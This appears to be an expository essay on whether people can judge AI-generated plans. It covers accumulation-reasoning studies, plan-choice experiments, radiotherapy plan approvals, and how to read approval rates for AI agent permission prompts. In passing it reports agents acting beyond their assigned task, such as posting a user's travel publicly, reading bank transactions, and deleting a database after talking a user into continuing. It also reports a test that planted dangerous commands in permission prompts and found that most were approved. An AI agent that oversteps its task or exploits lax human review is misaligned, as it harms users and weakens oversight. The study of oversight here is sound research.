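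Later work has not settled the dispute. *Does correlation heuristic dependence reduce due to classroom teaching?* (Choudhary, Rao and Dutt, 2023) cites an experiment in which people who focused on separate details of a problem relied more on faulty methods than people who focused on the whole. It also cites research in which Chinese students with strong mathematical training did better than students at Western universities, which is evidence that the errors are not a fixed limit of human reasoning. *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation* (Sewell, Rayner and colleagues, 2017) reviews attempts to teach the climate problem by comparing the air to a bathtub. The comparison helped in some studies, but its effect depended on people's education and on whether they also saw graphs of the flows.

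Presentation probably matters somewhat, but it doesn't account for all of the difficulty. Even with the bar graph, 31 per cent could not find the minute when the stock was largest. However, all four formats showed the flows and left readers to infer the stock. A planner could instead print the expected stock for each year. The council could then read "year 19: no fish" without having to reason about accumulation, though it would still need the forecast to be right.

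### Simulation, causal instruction and teaching

A simulator forecasts a plan's consequences and lets people change the inputs. *Experience in a Climate Microworld* (Kumar and Dutt, 2018) used one in which the player sets yearly emissions and removal, then presses a button to move forward several years. A tank on the screen represents the atmosphere, and the player tries to keep its level at a red line.

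In their first experiment, 100 students at an Indian technology institute either played two rounds of this game or spent the same time on an unrelated task. They all then did the climate drawing task on paper, and the players made fewer errors. Some of the players had practised on versions about blood sugar or heat in a room, and their drawings improved too, which suggests they had learned something more general than facts about carbon dioxide. In a second experiment, 90 students made about as many errors after practising on difficult patterns as after practising on simple ones. In a third, 60 students did the drawing task, some with the simulator beside them, and those who could try out their ideas on it made fewer errors.

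The third experiment is the closest to helping a reviewer with a particular plan, because the students had the simulator while they worked. The first is more like training reviewers in advance. Participants in both still had to finish a task on paper, so they did not improve just by copying an answer from the screen.

Delay can limit what people learn from a simulator. Sewell and colleagues describe a study by Dutt and Gonzalez in which people had to keep a simulated climate within set bounds and lost money when they failed. They did better when they received feedback often and when the climate responded quickly. People seem to have more trouble learning to control slow systems by trial and error, though a forecast would be most useful for those systems.

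Sewell and colleagues tried explanation instead. Their participants played a policy director who sets a growth target every year and has to double the size of an economy by the end. Growth produces emissions, emissions accumulate and warm the planet, and warming harms the economy. In each round the economy changes by

R − αTE,

where R is the target, T the warming, E the size of the economy and α a constant for how much damage warming does. At first T is small, so a high target pays off handsomely. Warming arrives late, however, and when the damage αTE has grown larger than any target the player can set, no decision will make the economy grow again. A reviewer who judged the high-growth policy by its early years would see only success.

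Participants who learned beforehand how economic activity, emissions and warming affect one another came closer to the best possible result than those who did not. They also avoided dangerous levels of warming, although nobody had asked them to protect the climate. The benefit lasted for more than two hundred decisions. They may have gained caution more than foresight, since Sewell and colleagues describe the effect as a more cautious pursuit of the goal. A cautious player can avoid the point of no return without being able to predict when it would come. Such caution would still help a reviewer, but it might also lead her to refuse safe plans that come with a frightening explanation.

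Teaching people the general principles takes longer, and the evidence for it is mixed. Sterman compared two years of students in his MIT course. On the first day of class in 2007, 282 students drew a graph of the number of people in a store, and 46 per cent got it wrong. In 2008, 167 students did the same task in the ninth session, after two sessions on stocks and flows, some assigned chapters and one set of exercises, and 25 per cent got it wrong.

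Errors fell from 46 to 15 per cent for patterns in which the net flow changed at a steady rate, but only from 64 to 41 per cent for the hardest patterns. The students had not been assigned to the two years at random, but their backgrounds were similar and the same teacher gave the task in the same room. A bigger concern is that they did the task during a course about stocks and flows, so they had reason to look for them. Sterman doubts whether they would recognise the same structure outside the classroom, or remember how to deal with it years later.

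Earlier studies he reviews give further grounds for doubt. After a 90-minute crash course, scores on the simplest bathtub task rose from 36 per cent to 54 per cent, but only 64 of the 94 students took the second test, and those who missed it may have been the weaker ones. In another study, students did worse on a manufacturing problem after a full semester of such teaching than before it. In a related experiment, students showed no significant improvement on the climate task.

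Choudhary and colleagues got a better result with a longer course. They compared 45 students in India who had taken five months of classes with 45 who had taken none. Those who had taken the classes solved more problems and used the correlation heuristic less. The other group took no substitute course, so some of the difference could come from extra practice with graphs and mathematics.

### Applying the findings to AI plans

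The people in these experiments read graphs, drew lines or managed simulated climates. They did not review plans written by an AI system, so applying the results to AI plans is an argument by analogy.

The analogy is good when a plan changes a flow and the reviewer cares about the stock. Suppose an office's shared drive has 200 gigabytes free and gains 10 gigabytes of new files a week. An agent proposes to move 6 gigabytes of old files to other storage every week. Under this plan the drive will still fill up, in 50 weeks instead of 20. A manager who approves it expecting more free space has made the same mistake as the students who saw a shrinking loss as a gain. Reading the plan as prose might not prevent this mistake, given how badly students did when Cronin and colleagues put the store's figures into sentences.

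The analogy is weak for many other plans. Grigorev's database disappeared within one evening, and knowing about accumulation would not have saved it. The students also had about ten minutes and no expert to ask, whereas a fishery council can take months and consult a biologist. Someone approving a coding agent's plan between two meetings is closer to the students' situation.

In the fishery problem, the agent could also calculate the yearly stocks itself and attach the table to its plan. If the table is right, the council will make a better decision without understanding accumulation any better than before. But its approval then checks the plan only if some member could have told if the table were wrong.

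In the experiments with simulators, the researchers had built the simulators themselves and knew how the systems worked. But an agent that wrongly assumes the fish will always add 100 tonnes a year can build that assumption into a simulation. The simulation will then show the stock falling in a straight line to zero in year 50, and a council that trusts it will be just as mistaken as before, but more confident. The same risk would arise if developers showed simulated outcomes to people whose feedback trains a model.

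It helps if the reviewer can change the assumptions as well as the catch. A council member who switches growth from a fixed 100 tonnes to 10 per cent of the stock will see the fish run out in year 19 instead of year 50, and learn that the decision depends on how the stock grows. To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, the council needs records of how fast the fish multiplied when there were fewer of them.

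## Judgements on paper compared with results

The fishery council would have to wait about nineteen years to learn how well it had judged its plan. Many plans show their effects within minutes or months, so researchers can ask people to judge a plan, have someone carry it out, and compare the judgement with the result. To do this fairly, they must also carry out the plans that people disliked, because normally nobody executes a refused plan or finds out whether it would have worked.

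Two studies from 2025 met this condition. One used short plans for answering questions, and the other used proposals for research projects that each took about a hundred hours. A 2021 study of cancer treatment instead compared the plans doctors chose in an exercise with the plans they chose for patients about to start treatment.

### Choosing between two plans

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes Planorama, a website where 126 people answered questions with the help of AI-written plans. Half of the 300 multi-step questions were mathematics problems and half were trivia. For example, to say where the first tsar was born, a person must first find out who he was. Language models wrote two plans for each question, usually of two or three steps. Their instructions were to vary the strategy and the amount of detail and never to give away the answer.

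A user saw the question with both plans and picked the one that seemed likely to lead to the answer more accurately and quickly, or marked a tie. Planorama then gave the user one of the two plans at random. It showed the steps one at a time, with a calculator or web search, and allowed three minutes. Users made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times.

To find out which plan in a pair helped more, Balepur and colleagues had to separate the plan's effect from the skill of the people who used it. Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would know the answer after the first. Random assignment spreads skilled users evenly when there are many users, but an average of only eight or nine people carried out each plan, so one plan could easily have had more skilled users by chance.

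They used item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. In Planorama, each pairing of a question with a plan counts as one exam item. Leaving out some scaling constants, the chance that a user answers an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))),

where θ is the user's skill, β is the item's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the item separates strong users from weak ones.

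Suppose γ is 1, and a question has a good plan with difficulty 0 and a poor plan with difficulty 1. A strong user with skill 1 has a 73 per cent chance of success with the good plan and a 50 per cent chance with the poor one. For a weak user with skill −1, the chances are 27 and 12 per cent. If the strong users get the poor plan and the weak users get the good one, the poor plan will have the higher success rate, at 50 per cent against 27. But the strong users will also have done well on other questions, so the model can adjust for their skill and still rate the poor plan as harder.

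The difficulty estimate also has to fit the time users took on correct answers. It excludes times for wrong answers because a slow failure could mean either confusion or persistence. Both items in a pair contain the same question, so any difference in difficulty comes from the plans, and the plan with the lower difficulty is more helpful.

Users were poor at predicting which plan would be more helpful. The majority's favourite was the more helpful plan for 52.0 per cent of the mathematics questions and 55.7 per cent of the trivia questions, counting a tie as half. That works out to the majority being right on 152 questions and wrong on 129, with 19 ties. Tossing a coin for each of the 281 questions without a tie would do at least as well about one time in ten.

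AI judges did little better. GPT-4o correctly predicted which plan would help users more for 58.7 per cent of the mathematics questions and 56.3 per cent of the trivia questions. The best result, 62.7 per cent on trivia, came from giving the plans to an agent built on GPT-4o and seeing which one helped the agent more.

The users' low scores may be partly due to how helpfulness was measured. With so few people using each plan, the model will sometimes label the wrong plan as more helpful, and users who judged correctly will then be counted as mistaken. But correcting these labels could not raise the scores by much. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, a majority that scored 54 per cent would really have been right about 58 per cent of the time.

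Planorama assigned plans at random, so some users got the plan they had picked and others got the one they had passed over. Comparing these two cases is simpler and doesn't require the labels. With rare exceptions, users were about equally accurate and fast either way. This is also evidence against the idea that each user knew which plan suited them personally even though the majority's favourite was often wrong.

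Someone approving an agent's plan needs to know whether it will work for the agent. In Planorama, users' preferences matched the plan that worked better for the GPT-4o agent in 55.3 per cent of the mathematics questions and 49.0 per cent of the trivia questions. Planorama asked users which plan would help *them*, so this does not test how well people can judge plans for an agent. But the results give no reason to expect an agent to do better with the plans people prefer for themselves.

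The users were usually choosing between two reasonable plans, which is harder than telling a sound plan from a bad one. Only seven users failed the study's attention checks, some of which included a clearly incorrect plan. Planorama also tests only whether people can tell which plan is more helpful. The worst result of a bad choice was a few lost minutes and a wrong answer, and the plans had no side effects for users to foresee.

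### Why people preferred the less helpful plan

The users preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words in each step. In trivia they also liked plans that repeated words from the question, and in mathematics they liked plans with a limited vocabulary, perhaps because these looked orderly. Balepur and colleagues measured five such features, which together accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in preferences for mathematics and 14 per cent for trivia. The same features accounted for none of the variation in how helpful the plans were in mathematics and about 5 per cent in trivia, where shorter plans did help.

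Balepur and colleagues then read all 129 cases in which the majority preferred the less helpful plan. Some of the preferred plans had flaws that appeared only during execution. One question was which country the Auckland Aces' sport comes from. Users preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when one user tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. Everyone who used the other plan, which split the task into two smaller searches, got the answer. The text of the preferred plan contained no errors, so a reader could have foreseen the problem only by knowing how the search tool would respond to such a query.

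In other cases the wording seems to have misled people. For a question about the film-maker Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan had users look for his "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second wording, but it led five of them to a page about the film *John Carter*. Only 67 per cent of those who used that plan answered correctly, compared with 100 per cent for the other.

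For one mathematics question, users chose between a tidy plan that led to a wrong answer and a correct plan that ended with a needless instruction to round the result. Every user chose the tidy plan. They could have found its error by working through the calculation, so at least one of the flaws users missed was detectable on paper.

Familiarity may have misled users in a question about a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games, making 4 free throws and 5 two-point shots in each game. The question asks how many three-pointers she averages. Most users preferred to work with totals:

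345 − 60 − 150 = 135 points from three-pointers, or 45 shots, or 3 per game.

The other plan worked with a single game:

345 / 15 = 23 points, and 23 − 4 − 10 = 9 points from three-pointers, or 3 shots.

Both methods are correct, but 30 per cent of the people who used the totals got the right answer, compared with everyone who worked per game. Balepur and colleagues suggest that users chose the method they knew. The per-game plan may have worked better because it keeps the numbers small.

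These explanations are plausible guesses, because the researchers already knew which plans had failed when they looked for them and did not ask users to explain their choices.

They also examined 100 failed attempts by people and the GPT-4o agent on the least helpful plans. Most failed because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly. One user had to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six instead of seven. To foresee these failures, a reviewer would have had to judge how easily someone could get each step wrong, as well as whether the step was correct.

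### Research ideas before and after execution

A research proposal takes longer to carry out than a trivia plan, and much more can go wrong. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested proposals from their earlier study, in which expert reviewers had rated ideas written by researchers and by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The reviewers had found the AI ideas more novel and given them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

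For the new study, 43 researchers each spent about a hundred hours carrying out one of these ideas. They chose a topic, such as reducing bias or improving computer code, and received a random idea on that topic without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. People had written 19 of the ideas and AI had written 24, all about new ways of prompting language models. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas had come from, rated the papers and the code.

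These are the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution but lower on all four afterwards. On each measure, the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, by a margin too large to put down to chance.

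The AI ideas' lower final scores are weaker evidence. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, overall quality and soundness (which reviewers rated only after execution). But four or five people reviewed each paper, and reviews of the same paper are not independent. When each idea counts once, none of the final differences is statistically significant. The study shows that reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones before execution, but it does not establish that the AI ideas were worse.

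An idea's score on paper also poorly predicted how it would do against others of its kind. The correlation between scores before and after execution was weak in most cases, and it was moderately negative for the excitement scores of AI ideas. Noisy reviews and small groups would weaken any correlation, so these figures may slightly understate how well the first reviewers predicted results.

### Other explanations for the fall

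Only some of the reviewers rated ideas both before and after execution. If the later reviewers had been harsher overall, the human ideas should have lost points too, but their scores hardly changed on three of the four measures. The change in reviewers would explain the result only if the later ones particularly disliked the kind of idea that AI writes.

The possibility that reviewers judged finished papers more strictly than proposals is harder to dismiss. A finished paper gives them more to criticise, and the overall score of the human ideas did drop by 0.63 points. Stricter standards would make the AI ideas fall further only if they affected those ideas more. This could account for part of the fall if the AI ideas were weak in ways that reviewers examine only once results exist, such as the choice of what to compare the method with. That would not help someone who has to approve a plan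 in advance, because those weaknesses still affect how the plan turns out.

AI ideas lost a full point for novelty after execution, even though a method's novelty does not depend on whether it works. Perhaps a method looked more like existing ones once somebody had built it, or perhaps disappointing results lowered reviewers' opinion of the rest of the paper. Si and colleagues found that after execution the overall score correlated highly with all the other ratings, as one would expect if a general impression influenced each of them.

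Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the drop in the AI ideas' average score, even though they started higher, though it may explain part of the drop in people's ratings of their own understanding. Lucky first scores tend to fade, but this lowers a whole group's average only if someone picked the group for those scores. Here the ideas were grouped by who wrote them, and the researchers received them at random, so lucky and unlucky first scores should roughly cancel within each group. The 24 AI ideas could still have been a lucky batch, but that is unlikely because the AI ideas in the earlier study also had higher average scores.

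On effectiveness, the AI ideas fell 1.83 points further than the human ones. They led by 1.17 points on paper and finished 0.66 points behind, though that final gap could be due to chance.

The researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups, mostly to details such as the data used or the sample size, so their changes did not spoil the AI ideas. Those who received AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 in the other group, which may have held the AI projects back slightly. But reviewers gave the two groups' projects the same average score for code quality and found them about equally faithful to the original proposals.

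Six AI ideas did lose an important step, which was having people evaluate the results. That was too slow or expensive, so the researchers had a computer do it. One proposal would have recruited native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer had praised this as a possible major contribution. After a language model judged the answers instead, a reviewer complained that nobody could tell whether they had really improved. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the findings, but the proposal had earned credit for a step that nobody was going to carry out, so a reviewer should ask whether each step is practical as well as good.

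### What the first reviewers left out

Si and colleagues also compared the comments reviewers wrote before and after execution. Before execution, reviewers often assumed the method would work. One called the outcome of a proposal "pretty hard to predict" and said the proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. A high score given on that condition describes the best case and doesn't forecast what will happen. Approval of a plan can also rest on an unstated assumption that the plan will work.

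After execution, nearly all reviewers discussed the results. They also raised problems that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods and methods that would not work elsewhere. One objected that a method for shortening a model's answers needed too much computing power. A careful reader could probably have predicted some of this from the proposal, because running a model many times takes more computing power than running it once.

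These comments come closer than the scores to measuring whether people foresee problems, but a reviewer may have noticed a problem without mentioning it, especially when asked to judge the idea rather than list what might go wrong. The problems were also mostly reasons a project might disappoint. At worst, the researchers spent a few months on an idea that failed, with no damage to anyone's files or health.

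### Choosing for real patients

In both studies, the judgements had no consequences. Planorama assigned users' plans regardless of their choices, and the first reviewers' scores did not decide which ideas the researchers carried out. People may judge differently when a plan they approve will go ahead.

Radiotherapy offers a test because doctors routinely approve plans before treatment. A plan sets how the machine will deliver radiation and includes a calculation of the dose to each part of the body. The tumour needs a high dose, and the healthy organs around it should get as little as possible. A specialist or a computer program prepares the plan, and a radiation oncologist decides whether to use it.

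Chris McIntosh and colleagues at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto published a study of such decisions in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. According to a hospital statement, UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the oncologist treating each of 100 patients with prostate cancer compared a plan made by a specialist with one made by a machine-learning program. The oncologists did not know which was which. The program based its plan on the most similar of 99 earlier patients. Half of the 100 had already finished treatment, so the choice did not affect their care. The others were about to begin, and the oncologist's choice would decide which plan they received.

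The oncologists chose the machine's plan for 83 per cent of the patients in the exercise and for 61 per cent of those awaiting treatment. Hospital Healthcare, a trade publication, reports a 2 per cent probability of so large a gap arising by chance. With 50 patients in each group, the true fall could be between about 5 and 39 percentage points.

The real stakes are the obvious difference between the groups, but there may have been others. UHN describes the two sets of patients as similar in age and disease, but they were different patients and were not randomly assigned to the groups. If the specialists' plans were a little better in the second group, the oncologists would have had good reason to choose them more often. Hospital Healthcare reports that McIntosh and colleagues could not fully explain the fall.

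Thomas Purdie, one of the study's leaders, offers an explanation in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021). When the plans were of similar quality, he says, physicians deciding for real patients went back to the kind of plan they had used before. They could do this without knowing who had made each plan, because the machine's plans looked different. If he is right, familiarity influenced these experts much as it may have influenced the people choosing a method for the basketball problem. But doctors also have a good reason to prefer a familiar kind of plan, because they have seen how earlier patients fared with it.

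The study measures willingness to act. It does not show whether the doctors were right to change their choices, which would require following the patients for years and comparing cures and side effects. It also does not show that the doctors became more cautious in general, because they had to choose between two plans, and when they did not choose the machine's plan they used another specialist's.

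### Acceptable plans and preferred plans

The oncologists also said whether each plan was acceptable for treatment, which is closer to approving a single plan. *AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?* (Bassett, 2021) reports that they accepted 92 per cent of the machine's plans in the exercise and 86 per cent when treatment would follow. The difference is three patients out of 50, which could easily be chance. On this evidence, real stakes affected which plan the oncologists preferred much more than which plans they accepted.

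Doctors can judge a plan acceptable and still prefer another. *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026) reports a later study at a hospital in Heidelberg, in which doctors compared automated and standard plans for 22 patients before treatment, again without knowing which was which. They judged 19 of the automated plans and 21 of the standard ones acceptable. But when asked to choose between them, they chose the standard plan for eleven patients and the automated one for four, called the plans equivalent for six, and rejected both for one.

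A doctor who had seen only the automated plans would presumably have approved most of them, including many for which a better plan was available. People reviewing an AI agent's plan also usually see only one plan. Their approval means that the plan seemed good enough, but they might have preferred another if they had seen it.

The doctors in Heidelberg had this preference because the automated system usually marked a smaller area to treat, with a median volume of 54 cubic centimetres against 68. Neugebauer and colleagues warn that if the area is too small, part of the target may receive too little radiation. The smaller areas were not necessarily mistakes, though. The comparison also put the system at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it worked from a single type of scan, while the doctors who marked the standard areas could use other images when they had them.

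Automated plans did better in another study at Princess Margaret. *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 people with brain tumours. The treating oncologist usually saw two plans made by specialists and one made with machine learning. The machine-learning plans made up 34.5 per cent of those shown and 36.1 per cent of those chosen for treatment, so the doctors neither favoured nor avoided them. Of the plans they rated, the doctors accepted 54 of 58 made with machine learning and 103 of 110 made by specialists.

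Neither study repeated the comparison between an exercise and a real decision. The doctors in Heidelberg might have chosen just as few automated plans if nothing had depended on their choice, and those in the brain study might have chosen more. The fall from 83 to 61 per cent still comes from a single study of one type of cancer. It justifies checking whether doctors make the same choices in practice as in an exercise, but it is a poor basis for predicting how large the change will be elsewhere.

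In a Stanford study, *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an early judgement held up reasonably well. Five doctors first compared automated and manual plans for ten patients who had already finished treatment for head and neck cancer. Most of the doctors preferred the automated plan for seven patients and the manual one for two, and considered the plans equivalent for the last. The hospital adopted the system, and Kovalchuk and colleagues later compared 500 automated plans with 500 manual ones from before the change.

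The automated plans still spared healthy organs, though by less than in the trial. The maximum dose to the brainstem was 3.6 units lower on average, compared with 5.1 in the first ten patients, and the maximum dose to the spinal cord was 2.1 units lower, compared with 2.9. The two sets of 500 came from different years, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. These doses were also calculated from the plans. They show that the system kept producing the kind of plan the doctors had liked, but they don't show whether patients had fewer side effects.

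The doctors had advantages that most reviewers of AI plans lack. They were specialists judging a familiar kind of plan, and each plan came with a forecast of its main physical effect. A programmer reading an agent's plan to reorganise a database gets no comparable forecast of which data each step will affect. If the doctors' choices changed once a real patient was involved, less expert people's choices in an online exercise may poorly predict what they would do at work.

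Real stakes do not necessarily make people more likely to refuse a plan. A person at work has deadlines, and refusing may mean doing the job by hand, while refusing in an exercise has no such consequences. Grigorev had a lot at stake and still let the agent continue because its reason sounded right.

### Whether reviewers saw the danger

None of these studies directly tested whether people were aware of a plan's risks. Planorama users predicted how useful a plan would be, the research reviewers rated its quality, and the oncologists chose which plan they would use.

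The doctors in Heidelberg came closest, since they examined each plan for specific faults. They judged the plans for three patients unacceptable because the area that the automated system had marked for treatment overlapped a healthy organ, so no plan could give the target its full dose and keep the organ's dose within the hospital's limit. But a rejection shows only the risks that a reviewer caught, and finding the ones she missed requires checking what happens after she approves a plan.

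In a direct test, reviewers would write down what could go wrong with each plan and how likely it is. Researchers would then carry out every plan, including those the reviewers refused, and compare the predictions with the actual damage. For an AI agent that works on an office's shared drive, they could run the plans on a copy, where deleting the wrong folder harms nobody. The copy would need the same linked spreadsheets and access settings as the original, or the side effects that reviewers are most likely to miss would not occur in the test.

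## What approval rates show about reviewers

A company whose agent asks for approval can easily build a large record of people's decisions by logging every click. The approval rate is the share of all proposals shown to reviewers that they approve. It comes from real work, but careful and careless reviewers can have the same rate.

Suppose an agent shows the office manager 1,000 proposals over several months, and 10 of them would do harm. She might refuse those 10 and another 20 that were harmless. Or she might approve all 10 harmful ones and refuse 30 harmless ones, perhaps because she wanted to do those jobs herself. Her approval rate is 97 per cent in both cases.

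### Three quantities in one figure

An approval rate depends on how many of the proposals are harmful, how well the reviewer tells them from the harmless ones, and how ready she is to say yes. Let h be the share of proposals that are harmful, U the unsafe approval rate (the share of harmful proposals she approves) and L the legitimate approval rate (the share of harmless proposals she approves). Her overall approval rate is

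hU + (1 − h)L.

Her skill and her readiness to approve both affect U and L.

When harm is rare, the approval rate for harmful proposals (U) has almost no effect on the overall approval rate. Suppose 1 per cent of proposals are harmful, and two reviewers treat harmless proposals the same way. If one approves every harmful proposal and the other refuses them all, their overall approval rates differ by only one percentage point. A high approval rate in everyday work therefore shows mainly that people approve harmless proposals, as they should. However, a reviewer who refuses 3 per cent of all proposals cannot have stopped every harmful one if more than 3 per cent were harmful.

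An overall approval rate does not show what share of bad proposals reviewers let through. Two experiments produced the same rate from different behaviour. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who judged every action approved 40.3 per cent of those 7 and 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required, or 73 per cent overall. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half the proposals broke the user's rules. People who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55.0 per cent of those and 91.7 per cent of the harmless ones, again 73 per cent overall. The two groups judged different proposals, so this does not prove that Yan's participants were more perceptive.

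### Deciding which proposals count as harmful

An unsafe approval rate depends on which proposals the researcher counts as harmful. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as harmful. Among the people who judged every action, 20.6 per cent let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, 35.3 per cent let it read recent bank transactions, and 88.2 per cent let it call the airport to confirm a flight. People who approved the call may just have found it helpful, and probably had not missed a danger. Without the call, the group's approval rate for actions outside the task falls from 40 to 32 per cent.

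People also disagree about which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. A reviewer could therefore have a high unsafe approval rate because she approved actions that another judge would have called safe. Hossain and colleagues reduced this problem by giving reviewers' users explicit restrictions, such as sending the auditor only summary totals, so that a proposal either broke a stated rule or did not.

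### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory is a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements that people make on uncertain evidence. It separates how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case from their tendency to favour one answer. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the method to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

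Imagine that every proposal gives the reviewer an impression of how risky it is, which she could express as a number. Harmful proposals have higher numbers on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some harmful proposals look innocent and some harmless ones look alarming. She refuses any proposal whose number exceeds a certain line. Her sensitivity, which psychologists call d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Her response bias, c, is how far her line lies from the point halfway between them. Both follow from the two approval rates:

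d′ = z(L) − z(U)

c = [z(L) + z(U)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who approves 84 per cent of harmless proposals and 16 per cent of harmful ones has a sensitivity of 2 and no bias. If she approves 84 per cent of both kinds, her sensitivity is 0, which means she cannot tell them apart, and her bias is 1, which means she approves readily. The formulas assume that the impressions form two bell curves of equal width. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same assumption to measure how well people accept correct AI advice and reject incorrect advice. It counts only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, because someone who already agreed had no advice to weigh.

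When a reviewer changes where she draws the line, her approval rates for harmful and harmless proposals move in the same direction. If she becomes stricter, she will refuse more of both. She can refuse more harmful proposals without refusing more harmless ones only if her sensitivity improves, meaning she gets better at telling the two apart.

A strong readiness to approve is not always a fault. If a wrongly approved proposal costs K times as much as a needless refusal, the line that keeps her expected costs lowest is at

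c = ln[(1 − h) / (hK)] / d′.

Suppose 1 per cent of proposals are harmful and a reviewer's sensitivity (d′) is 1. If approving a harmful proposal is as bad as rejecting a harmless one, she should approve practically everything. If it is 99 times as bad, her best threshold is halfway between the averages for harmful and harmless proposals, and she will approve 31 per cent of the harmful ones and 69 per cent of the harmless ones. A reviewer who approves nearly every change to a scratch file may therefore be using her time well, though the same habit would be reckless for changes to a customer database.

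The way a system presents its proposals can change people's bias without making them more accurate. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk (2026) compared several forms of AI help with a decision and found no significant difference in overall accuracy, but with some forms, people needed less evidence than the comparison group to give a positive answer.

A reviewer's sensitivity also depends on what she can see, so low sensitivity is not always her fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 31 of 290 reports about agents and files involved approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do. It gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Even an expert who saw only that command could not tell whether the script was harmless or destructive.

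### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in everyday use, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which ask about single actions, and reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because the test changed only the text that testers saw.

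With so many testers, chance would shift that figure by only about two percentage points either way, so the conditions of the test are a bigger concern. Anthropic published the test in August 2026 to promote an automatic check that replaces most of these prompts, so it had a commercial reason to make human review look bad. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, and some may have recognised the danger but approved anyway because they had nothing to lose. They may also have varied in skill. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but paid developers in a chart from the announcement, according to Willison (2026).

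Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts, so readers cannot calculate how well the testers distinguished them from dangerous ones. If the testers also refused 13.6 per cent of ordinary prompts, they were not distinguishing between the two at all.

The test and everyday figures together allow an estimate of how many refusals concern danger. Suppose 1 per cent of everyday prompts are dangerous, and users refuse 13.6 per cent of those, as the testers did. Of 100,000 prompts, 1,000 would be dangerous, and users would refuse 136 of them. Users refuse 3,000 of the 100,000 in all, so about 4.5 per cent of refusals would concern danger, and the other 2,864 would have some other reason.

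An approval would be even less informative. Of the 97,000 approved prompts, 864 (0.9 per cent) would be dangerous, compared with 1 per cent of all prompts before review. On these assumptions, users would have a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.8 and a bias (c) of about 1.5 towards approval, though these estimates combine figures from users and testers, who may behave differently.

The figure of 1 per cent for dangerous prompts is a guess, and the share of refusals that concern danger depends heavily on it. That share would be less than half a per cent if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, and about 23 per cent if one in 20 were.

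The 97 per cent also covers only the prompts that people saw. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed, and Grigorev had also switched his off before the DataTalks.Club deletion. If the count therefore leaves out routine commands and the least cautious users, users probably let through more than 97 per cent of all actions.

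Yan's experiment shows how much the choice of denominator can matter. Another 35 participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They approved 66.8 per cent of the prompts they saw about actions outside the task, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that judged everything. But their "never" rules had already blocked 31 of those actions, so they weren't asked about some actions they would probably have refused. Of all the actions outside the task, including those that produced no prompt, 60.4 per cent went ahead. That is still well above 40.3 per cent, so the missing refusals explain only part of the gap.

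A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93 per cent for Claude Code. If it is comparable with the later rate, the share of prompts that users refuse has fallen from 7 to 3 per cent. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad proposals, or new rules may have changed which prompts appear.

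### Long sessions and planted errors

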